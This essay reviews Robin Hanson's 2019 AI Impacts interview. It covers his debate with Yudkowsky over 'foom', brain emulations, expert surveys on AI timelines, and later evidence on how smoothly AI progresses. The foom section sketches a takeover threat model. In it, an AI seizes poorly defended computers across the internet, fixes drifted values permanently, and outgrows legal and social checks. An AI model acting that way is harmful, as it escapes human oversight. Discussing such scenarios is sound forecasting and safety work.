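# Robin Hanson's 2019 AI Impacts interview on slow, distributed AI progress

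## The interview and the earlier dispute behind it

Robin Hanson is an American economist at George Mason University who began his career as an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. On 5 September 2019 he spoke with Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, about whether people should already be working to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He thought it was mostly too early. He believed human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can do, was a very long way off, and he expected it to arrive through many small advances, with ample warning. AI Impacts published the recording and a lightly edited transcript on 13 November 2019 as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

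The interview was part of a series exploring arguments that advanced AI would be safe "by default", according to AI Impacts' *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*. This roughly means safe without extra effort from people especially worried about the danger. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, lists the interviewees as Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Hanson, all relatively optimistic. The interviewers' standard proposition was that it is valuable to spend significant effort on work meant to reduce the risk from advanced AI. Bergal told Hanson that the question was about doing this work now rather than later.

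Shah summarised four of the conversations in the newsletter issue *AN #80* and found that the speakers shared doubts about the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought sudden jumps in progress fairly unlikely. But Bergal told Hanson during the interview that most of the people AI Impacts had talked to were more pessimistic than he was. Bergal thought they differed over how much time remains and how useful it is to work on the problem today. When announcing the interview, Bergal (2019) attributed much of Hanson's disagreement with the AI risk community to his longer timeline of a century to several centuries, compared with the fifty years AI researchers tend to give.

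### The foom argument

Hanson worked on AI from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames research centre. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he recalls presenting a paper on probability at the field's main conference in 1991, where a questioner asked how it could be AI if it used maths. He later became an economist and shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and then one of the few people writing about the dangers of AI.

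In the second half of 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog about a scenario they called "foom", in which one AI project goes from modest ability to overwhelming superiority in a very short time. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, published the book.

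In a post of 18 November 2008, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not appear within a century, and that some people should be thinking about how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Even Hanson's figure isn't negligible for an event of that size, and he has never argued that nobody should think about it.

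As Hanson retold the argument in 2019, it has four premises:

1. The change happens very fast.
2. It happens in one place.
3. Once it has begun, nobody can do much to influence it.
4. Nobody can predict when or where it will begin.

Yudkowsky expected fast progress because an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements. Humans have built up science and technology for millennia, but with brains that stayed much the same. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares the two cases to drawing a fixed return on a bond and reinvesting the returns. If an unchanging researcher adds to ability *y* at a constant rate *m*, then *y = mt*, a straight line. If the rate of improvement is proportional to ability, then *dy/dt = my*, and *y* grows exponentially, as *e^(mt)*. Technology already grows roughly exponentially with unchanged human brains doing the research, so he expected even steeper growth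 once the research improved the researcher. He argued that such a loop should either peter out or run away, and that moderate growth would require an unlikely coincidence.

One reader objected in the comments that *m* can take any value, so the equation sets no threshold between slow and fast. That is true of the equation, but the threshold comes from another of Yudkowsky's comparisons, with a pile of uranium. If each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements, the total, counting the first, is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …. With *k* = 0.9 the total never passes 10, while with *k* = 1.1 it has no limit, and the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements. Even above the threshold of *k* = 1, a round could take a minute or a decade.

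Yudkowsky had other reasons for expecting AI to improve quickly. Processors in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. An AI might multiply its hardware almost at once by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet. He also took the gap between humans and chimpanzees as slight evidence that there might be a natural threshold in the design of minds. He declined to turn any of this into a numerical forecast, and said in the debate that his argument would hold as well for a foom lasting two years as for one lasting a week.

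Yudkowsky argued separately that the change would happen in one place. He observed that AI programs with different designs could not trade what they had learned. Programmers could get data from elsewhere, but each program had to do its own learning. Likewise, he thought it would be far easier for an AI to modify its own code than to sell the modification to an AI built differently. So he expected one system to pull ahead. Hanson, as Yudkowsky understood him, expected a large and varied population of specialised AIs that traded skills and grew together with the economy.

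The loss of influence follows partly from the speed and partly from what Yudkowsky thought would happen to the AI's goals. A carelessly built AI would alter itself haphazardly at first, and its values might drift. Later it would become clever enough to guarantee that each new version kept the last one's values, which would then be fixed permanently. Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, observes that the law, competition, social norms and politics that keep powerful organisations in check might all fail against a system stronger than the rest of the world combined.

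These premises imply that people should act early, because the only chance to affect the outcome comes before the foom starts, and it could start at any time. In the interview, Hanson considered an extreme case in which AI arrives in one sudden event after an average wait of two centuries. The chance that it arrives next year is then 1 in 200, or half a percent, which he called "pretty high" for something one can't undo. Over a decade, the chance is about 5%.

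Hanson grants all of this, calling it "a perfectly plausible argument given that scenario," but he doubts the scenario. He presses hardest on the premise about place. In 2017 he wrote that one must believe a team that starts out tiny can quickly become better than everyone else put together, including rival AI teams, at improving its own abilities. It isn't enough to believe that machines will become far smarter than people, that this will happen soon, or that a world full of smart machines will grow much faster than ours.

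This falls short of a case for waiting in two ways. First, the argument rests on an unstated assumption that work done before anyone knows the AI's design will be of some use, which Hanson disputes on separate grounds. Second, doubting foom removes one reason for haste without showing that there are no others. Hanson wrote in 2017 that foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI risk at that time. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, cited Christiano, who found the work urgent even though he did not think foom highly likely.

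### Two ways of forecasting

Much of the 2008 debate was about how to forecast. An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases have gone, while an inside view is based on the particular workings of the case. Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for familiar kinds of project, where people are reliably too optimistic, but he thought it became unreliable when the underlying causes change. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. Human engineers produced that trend, so if minds running a million times faster replaced them, he would expect progress to speed up, however long the old trend had held.

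Hanson preferred concepts that economists had tested on many other cases of growth, and distrusted ones that Yudkowsky had worked out alone for a single unprecedented event. Still, he saw a 25% to 50% chance that the long series of growth patterns he relied on would not continue.

An outside view also depends on which cases one counts as similar. Hanson compared AI with software, farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought the right comparisons were the origin of life and the origin of human minds, and sudden takeovers seem less strange to anyone who starts from those cases. They never settled this. They debated again before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, where the vote went from 45–40 in Yudkowsky's favour to 33–32 in Hanson's. Hanson (2011) put little weight on the result in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, since contrarians usually "win" such debates.

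By 2019 Hanson framed the dispute in terms of "lumpiness", the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. Foom is the extreme case, in which nearly all the progress comes from a single advance.

### The world of the ems

Hanson also had his own scenario, based on brain emulations, or ems. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. It would count as human-level AI, although its makers would not need to understand how it thinks. Hanson could therefore agree in 2008 that machine intelligence would probably come within a century, while accepting that hand-written AI was many decades from success. In a research proposal, Hanson later distinguished three routes to human-level AI: emulating brains, steadily accumulating software tools, and a dramatic breakthrough in the architecture of minds.

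His book *The Age of Em* (2016) asks what kind of society emulations would produce. Most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. Because copying is cheap, the supply of workers grows until wages fall to about the cost of running an em, and ems do nearly all the work. They live in a few dense cities of computer hardware, spend their leisure in comfortable virtual surroundings, and typically think about a thousand times as fast as a human. An em may split off a copy for a few hours' work and then let the copy end. Hanson had already suggested in the 2008 debate that such beings might be "only mildly upset at death" while other recent copies survived. The economy doubles every month or so. Humans have retired, and those with investments live on them. The age may last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as a thousand years or more.

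### What Hanson claimed in 2019, and what he left out

The interview ranges widely, but its main claims are few:

- Human-level AI is probably at least a century away, and perhaps several.
- Progress in AI, like most innovation, consists largely of small steps.
- Intelligence is a collection of many tools, few of them fully general.
- Most problems with AI will show themselves in concrete form before it is too late to deal with them.
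- It is therefore too early for much work on AI risk, and the subject takes up far too much of the attention that people give to the future.

The claim about tools supports the claim about small steps, since no single discovery can add much to a mind that depends on thousands of separate abilities. Small steps also make the arrival date more predictable. If the average wait is two centuries and progress comes in one large step, the risk is half a percent every year, starting now. Hanson said that with small steps the wait might be 10% shorter or longer, or 180 to 220 years, so there would be no danger next year.

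Hanson's case for waiting depends on both human-level AI being far off and progress coming in small steps. If progress is lumpy, the foom argument still applies even with a late average date, and if human-level AI is close, even steady progress leaves little time to prepare. Hanson more or less conceded the second point when Bergal described Christiano's research, which assumes that advanced AI will resemble existing systems. He had no objection to the research on the assumption that current techniques would lead to broad human-level AI within twenty years, but he thought that unlikely. Bergal was right that the dates explain much of the disagreement, but a late date alone would not have led Hanson to his conclusion. He also expected timely warning, which steady progress doesn't guarantee because the first serious failures could still be large.

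Hanson says less about ems and timelines in the interview than readers who know his reputation might expect. He mentions ems once, citing his book as an example of a scenario that deserves more attention. He doesn't say there that ems will arrive first, and he doesn't give a new date. When Long quoted his 2012 estimate and asked whether it was still roughly his timeline, Hanson distinguished the average date from the chance of an early surprise. When Bergal later described his estimate as "at least a century or maybe centuries", Hanson defended the reasoning behind it without restating a number. The century in AI Impacts' summary is therefore the 2012 figure, which he stood by.

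Bergal also asked how likely AI was to pose a significant risk of harm if nobody made special efforts on safety. Hanson warned about crying wolf and gave no probability. He said little directly about how many developers would share in the progress. He rejected the idea that a takeoff would happen in one place, and he admitted that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players, did not fit a picture of all teams advancing equally. But his evidence in the interview concerns the size of advances. His view that rivals would copy an innovation or trade with its owner before anyone gained a decisive lead appears instead in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), the notes of an earlier discussion.

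## Why Hanson expected a century or more, with brain emulations first

### The 2012 estimate

Hanson's date comes from an informal survey that he began in August 2012, when he returned to his old field for a conference on probability in AI. The demonstration that most impressed him was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and thought only 7.9% described something important in the video, which Hanson considered a good result on such a hard problem. The talks also led him to ask how much of the distance to human ability the field had covered in twenty years. He guessed 5–10% for the areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration, and the few other veterans he asked there roughly agreed.

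He then extrapolated that if 20 years cover 10% of the distance, the whole distance takes 200 years (20/0.10), and if they cover 5%, it takes 400 (20/0.05). This method, called a fractional-progress estimate, extrapolates from experts' answers about what share of the distance to human level their subfield has covered in a given time. In 2012 Hanson cautiously estimated at least a century, and maybe a great many. In *The Age of Em* he estimated two to four centuries for half of AI's subfields to reach human level. He expected human-level AI to take longer because it probably needs most of the subfields.

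Until 2017 he kept asking experts he met the same question. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Wendy Hall less than 1% for computer-assisted training. But Claire Cardie thought natural language processing had come 20% of the way, and Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling) had passed human ability two decades earlier. Hanson asked people to judge their field as researchers saw it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out an area that did well. This is a sensible guard against cherry-picking, but it leaves out areas that have emerged since.

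According to the summary of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, only one respondent noticed acceleration, but the table below it lists four. Three of them, David Kelley, Henry Kautz and Jeff Legault, answered in 2015 or 2016 and placed the acceleration within the previous two to five years. With hindsight, these look like the most informative answers Hanson got. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was then spreading through the field, and a twenty-year average hides such a recent change.

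### Asking more people

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares the answers Hanson collected with those from a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. To estimate the years remaining from 2020 until human-level AI, AI Impacts divided the years each respondent had worked by the share of the distance covered in that time, then subtracted the years worked and the years between the answer and 2020. A 2012 answer of 5% over twenty years gives 400 − 20 − 8 = 372 years, which is also the median for Hanson's sample.

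| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in subfield | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years in subfield | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in subfield | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

Hanson had suggested splitting the answers by experience, because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Experience explains only part of the gap, since 142 years is still well under half of 372. The 142-year figure also comes from only eight people.

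It is also unclear why veterans give answers that imply later dates. Newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, or most of the progress may be recent, so veterans average it with slower early years. I expect the second explanation matters more, because 67% of the 2016 respondents said progress in their subfield was speeding up.

The 2016 survey covered only machine learning, while Hanson's respondents included people in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which might turn out to be necessary for human-level AI. Both calculations assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but a few fast-moving subfields might be enough, or an essential one might not exist yet.

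### Why he distrusted the shorter forecasts

Researchers who are simply asked for a date usually give a much earlier one than Hanson's. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Hanson told AI Impacts that he accepted that people answer forty or fifty years, but he doubted that anyone should believe those answers.

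One reason was that the answers change with the wording. Hanson recalled that researchers expected most people to lose their jobs about twice as far in the future as they expected computers to do nearly everything. That is odd, because if computers can do everything more cheaply, employers will use them. The inconsistency persisted in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Its 2,778 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance to the full automation of all occupations until 2116. The occupations question was about feasibility, so slow adoption can't explain the gap. At least one of the two dates must be badly wrong, although the inconsistency alone doesn't show that it is the early one.

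Hanson's other reason came from construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. When people think abstractly, they trust simple theories and neglect messy details. Someone may be sure they will have a happy marriage one day but unsure whether their current relationship will last the week. Hanson thought people are overconfident in the same way when they answer questions about AI in general. A researcher who has spent twenty years on one problem knows what obstacles remain, so Hanson put more trust in that researcher's sense of progress.

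Katja Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, agreed that direct questions might invite overoptimism, but listed other explanations. Hanson's sample was small and might have happened to cover slow subfields. He asked his question in conversation, and the answers matched his own view, so he might somehow have encouraged people to agree with him. Respondents might also have thought of steady exponential growth as "no acceleration".

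The 2016 survey gave some support to these doubts. Its respondents' median answer to a direct question was 40 years, or 2056, the same date AI Impacts got by extrapolating from their estimates of fractional progress. Other wordings of the question gave less consistent results. Still, if near and far thinking were the main cause of the disagreement, the two methods should have given different dates in this larger sample as well.

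### The objection from computing power

Hanson's method relies on past experience, which he said is a guide only while the field stays in a similar regime, with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. Mark Xu, working from interviews with Carl Shulman, objected that one part of the old regime, the rapid growth in computing power, could not last for centuries. The computing power available to AI researchers had grown about a thousandfold over the twenty years that Hanson's respondents were judging.

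Assuming that progress continues as before means assuming that this growth continues too. A thousandfold increase every 20 years for 372 years comes to 1,000^(372/20), or about 10^56. Xu combined two trends to get a lower figure, 10^53. If the world economy grows by 3.5% a year, the money available for the largest training run rises about 10^5-fold over that period. If the price of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar buys 10^48 times as much computing.

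GPT-3, then the leading language model, took about 10^23 operations to train, so the largest training run at the end of the period would take 10^76. This is far more than evolution used to produce human minds, and more than conventional computers could perform with all the solar energy that has ever reached the Earth. Xu knew that the trend would exceed physical limits and treated this as a reason to reject the estimate.

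The experts may have judged past progress correctly, but their numbers still shouldn't be extrapolated in a straight line. Xu illustrated this with savings. At 10% interest a year, $1 takes 217 years to become $1 billion, and only 24 more to become $10 billion. A saver who extrapolated in a straight line from the first billion would expect the whole process to take 2,174 years, about nine times the actual figure. The saver would get a much better estimate by counting tenfold increases instead of dollars.

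Xu thought progress in AI probably looks similar, with much of the visible gain coming from the last few multiplications of computing power. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolution's time had passed and 90% of the growth in brain size had happened, yet few people would say an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities is 90% of the way to a human.

One can reply that computing power is not the bottleneck, and that researchers with unlimited computers still wouldn't know what to build. Hanson made a similar point in the interview. But he had also suggested elsewhere that there may always be plenty of good ideas for algorithms, most of which researchers can't explore until hardware improves. If so, he can't easily dismiss a 10^53-fold increase in computing power as irrelevant. Xu's objection is strongest against the 372-year figure. The 142-year figure implies a training run of about 10^43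 operations, which Xu found extremely high but more arguable.

### Why emulations would come first

If ordinary AI needs two to four centuries, another technology has plenty of time to arrive first. An em requires scans that record a brain's cells and connections in fine detail, models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and computers large and cheap enough to run the result. Its makers don't need to understand how it thinks, so the slow progress that Hanson's respondents reported is little help in predicting when ems will arrive.

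Hanson expected ems to speed up the rest of AI by speeding up the economy. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries contain twenty doublings. If ems arrive halfway, after 150 years, ten doublings of progress remain before ordinary AI reaches human level. An em economy that doubles every month would complete those doublings in ten months instead of another 150 years.

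This calculation ties AI progress to economic growth rather than to the number of years passed. Twenty doublings make the economy about a million times larger, which sounds much less absurd than 10^53. But computing power grew far faster than the economy during the years the experts were judging, and Hanson would need a reason to leave out that growth.

Brain emulation remains a long way off. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, along with recordings of activity from about 75,000 of its neurons. Building an em requires knowing how each cell behaves as well as which cells connect, and a wiring diagram shows only the connections.

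### Hanson's date against the record

Hanson later put his median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a reply to a magazine's question. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news when he wrote it, so the piece dates from 2021 or soon after. He still thought ems "a bit more likely" than systems based on large language models to reach that level first. He was very uncertain about the date, but pretty sure that human-level AI would not come in the next thirty years. He wrote that dramatic demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, and that one of them had drawn him into the field in 1983.

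Expert opinion has moved away from Hanson's view. The aggregate forecast in AI Impacts' surveys barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2059 (*2022 ai expert survey results*, 2022). In the 2023 survey it moved up to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters,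 people with strong forecasting records. Allowing for the 20% chance of no such agreement this century, the date with even odds falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, about a century before Hanson's.

Even these forecasters may be underestimating the pace of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, with AI experts somewhat closer. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Part of the error resembled the saver's mistake, though over months instead of centuries. Todd attributed it to treating a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, when on a steady exponential trend the equal step is from 10% to 20%.

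The largest surprise came in mathematics. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points in a plane. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded that July, Rob Wiblin (2026) was still a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. In September OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027.

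Hanson could reply that people in the 1960s also thought a machine able to play chess could do anything. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, since a computer can often check the answer, and none of his respondents was judging it. Language is a fairer test because it was in his sample. Kautz said in 2016 that language research had come 10% of the way in twenty years. At that rate it would have reached 15% by 2026. Cardie's more generous figure implies about a third. Neither total is believable for systems that can carry out a day's skilled programming from written instructions. Hanson's method has failed in this subfield, whether or not his final date proves right.

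His warning about neglected obstacles has held up better. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where an AI manager hired staff and arranged the electricity, but also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. In a simulated vending-machine business, models made around $10,000, while the test's creators thought a good human player could make over $60,000. The models were improving at such work, but Wiblin knew of no measure that could show whether the gap between their performance on it and on tidier tasks was closing.

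Hanson also proposed his own measure, the share of the world's pay that goes to AI, which he said was very low and rising very slowly. It is still low. Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026, less than a tenth of a percent of the world economy. But the share is no longer rising slowly. By Wiblin's figures, the two companies' revenue had been growing at an annualised rate of 700% over the previous six months.

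A median date of 2119 or 2150 can't be proved wrong in 2026 unless human-level AI has already arrived. It is also too early to tell whether brain emulations will come first, although language models have advanced much further towards human-level ability than emulations have. Hanson's prediction of at least thirty more years without human-level AI can be tested much sooner, because it runs to the early 2050s. The experts surveyed in 2026 expect AI to match professionals at non-physical work at about that time, if it does so this century.

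## Whether progress comes in small steps and from many developers

### How lumpiness changes the odds

The chance of an early surprise depends on how many separate advances are still missing, not only on the average wait of 200 years. Suppose *n* equal steps remain, they come one after another, and each has a constant chance of arriving in any year. If the average total wait is 200 years whatever the value of *n*, the standard deviation, roughly how far the date tends to fall from that average, is 200/√*n* years.

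| Equal steps remaining | Standard deviation of the date | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 5 years at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 2.5% | 22% |
| 4 | 100 years | 0.0004% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 20 years | practically zero | practically zero |

With four steps, each takes 50 years on average, so an average of 0.1 steps happen in five years. The chance of completing all four in that time is roughly 0.1⁴/24, or 4 in a million. With 100 steps, the date varies by only about 10%, as Hanson said in the interview.

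These odds assume that someone knows roughly how many steps remain. Hanson acknowledged that if people have no idea how close they are, the arrival date is still close to random. He trusted experienced researchers to know that the field was far off. But if there is a 10% chance that three of the four steps are already complete, the chance of human-level AI within five years is about 1%, some 2,500 times higher than in the table.

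The odds also assume a constant pace. Small steps make the date of human-level AI more predictable only if the pace is predictable too. If the pace increased tenfold, 100 steps would still rule out a surprise within five years, but human-level AI would arrive in about 20 years instead of 200.

### Citations, locomotives and AlphaGo

Hanson's most concrete measure of lumpiness was citations. On Overcoming Bias he cited research showing that most fields have nearly the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. A few papers get a great many citations, but Hanson said in the interview that they account for a relatively small share of the total. He expected machine learning to follow the same pattern and said that a much lumpier one could change his mind. He acknowledged that citations might reflect an advance's rank within its field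 instead of its size, in which case every field would look alike, but he thought this unlikely.

In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that mathematics and engineering have the same citation pattern and still produce sudden advances. The Poincaré conjecture had stood for about a century when Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on ideas from the 1980s, but until then nobody knew whether those ideas would lead to a proof or how far away one was. Few people knew how close powered flight was until the Wright brothers achieved it. Byrnes's examples show that nobody can tell from citations how close a breakthrough is, which is what Hanson needed to know, but they don't show that most progress comes from large advances.

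Hanson also recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, which showed fairly smooth improvement. He said that big ideas usually need many small ones to make them work, and this evens out the pace. He named nuclear weapons as one of the exceptions. A reader of his blog pointed out that many small improvements had each added nothing to the yield of a bomb, until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. In 2020 AI Impacts published a search for such jumps in the history of technology. It found ten, including the first nuclear weapons, that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. The researchers were looking for jumps, so their count doesn't show how common jumps are.

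AlphaGo looked like a jump in AI. Yudkowsky pointed to its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which discarded everything people had learned about Go and played even better. Hanson answered that one large jump, like one large earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of the usual size, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. In the interview he recalled an analysis that found AlphaGo ahead of the trend over time, but on trend for the computing power devoted to it. This suggests that its makers had not found a uniquely powerful idea. But a company can buy a lot of computing power at once, so jumps could still come with little warning.

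### Tools, brains and cockroaches

Hanson also expected small steps because he thought that in schools, firms and whole nations, most of the value comes from specific tools and relatively little from the most general ones. If a typical innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will be small. Someone who expects large ones in AI has to believe that intelligence is fundamentally simple, with perhaps ten pieces instead of 100,000. Hanson suspected that this belief appeals to academics because they picture intelligence as whatever made John von Neumann a better mathematician than everyone else.

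Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since humans quickly came to dominate chimpanzees. Hanson deferred to researchers who attribute this to cultural evolution, in which people accumulate skills by copying one another. Copying requires close observation, the ability to map another person's movements onto one's own, and fine motor control. Humans needed only modest improvements in each, and their brains have much the same architecture as chimpanzees' brains.

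A reader who commented on AI Impacts' transcript accepted the biology but argued that if modest changes took humans past a threshold with enormous consequences, a laboratory that improves its AI gradually might cross another without realising it. To answer this, Hanson would have to show that there are no such thresholds ahead, or that people could spot them early. This objection is more damaging than Byrnes's because it means that even small steps might not give the warning Hanson expected.

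Hanson used insects to argue that computing power isn't enough. Computers had passed the estimated computing power of a cockroach well before 2019, but there was still no machine that could do everything a cockroach does. Long suggested testing AI on a few of a bee's mental tasks, but Hanson wanted an artificial bee that could live in a hive, or a simulated insect that could survive predators and parasites.

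Hanson compared the brain to a program of 100,000 lines that spends 90% of its time on 100 of them. Because a brain runs everything in parallel, those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume. A researcher could therefore understand what most of the brain's volume does while understanding very little of the program.

The cockroach example shows that hardware needs suitable software, but people don't have to write that software by hand. Hanson recognised that a machine-learning system with far more computing power than a brain might find that software by searching. This would depend on how close existing techniques were to the right ones, and he doubted they were close.

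### General-purpose models after 2020

The evidence on this point has gone against Hanson. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that modern AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a system to predict a very large body of data, though from afar they may look like a diverse set of techniques for particular abilities. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity improved as prediction did.

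A trained model may contain thousands of specialised tools, as Hanson could still argue, but developers no longer have to discover them one at a time. Open Philanthropy's staff made this distinction when they spoke to him in 2016. They found it more plausible that a few insights would let an AI learn many abilities quickly than that the insights would supply those abilities directly.

A similar argument arose in 2019 over Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI would consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. Shah replied that systems trained as a whole had been beating systems that people had divided into parts. Hanson, in his Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?*, called it a vast exaggeration to conclude that much more capable systems would have little internal structure. He compared the critics to people who had expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms.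 Today's models do have internal structure, but they handle far more tasks than Drexler's proposal implied.

Hanson also proposed a direct test in which researchers would separately vary a system's architecture and the effort they put into it, to see how much each affects performance. An architecture that improves performance by 10% is worth having but won't change when human-level AI arrives, while one that makes a system 100 times better could let one team suddenly leap ahead.

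Patel and Han came close to running this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They trained small language models with different combinations of public methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gain from better models averages about 24% a year and combines many changes to architecture and training.

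That is more than 10%, but far less than a hundredfold gain. However, all the models were transformers, the design behind nearly all modern language models, so the experiment could not measure the gain from inventing the transformer in 2017. Patel and Han add that the main benefit of better models may have been to make much larger training runs possible, which small experiments can't show.

### Smooth progress at a changing pace

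One measure of the pace is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, in a smooth trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026. The best horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours in November 2026, whereas doubling every seven months would have brought it to about seven hours. The comparison is rough because METR had added harder tasks.

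The doubling time seems fairly reliable. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The time horizons themselves are less reliable and may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

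METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it might not extend far beyond programming and mathematics. These findings still give some support to Hanson's emphasis on messy details.

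Progress in pretraining loss looks less smooth. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which the company had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

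This apparent lump may have come from small steps. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, solving the problem let two years of ordinary research take effect at once, and let the company use computing power that it had been unable to exploit. If so, Hanson was right that research moves in small steps, but the reader who warned of thresholds was also right that its results can arrive suddenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports a concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and notes that the test sample was small.

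AI also kept improving while the loss was flat. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica reports that they scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a general index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

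Progress since 2020 has been smoother overall than on any single measure, because one method advanced while another stalled. This fits Hanson's view that most innovation is gradual. But his forecast of a long timeline also depended on a steady pace, and the pace has changed.

### How widely the gains spread

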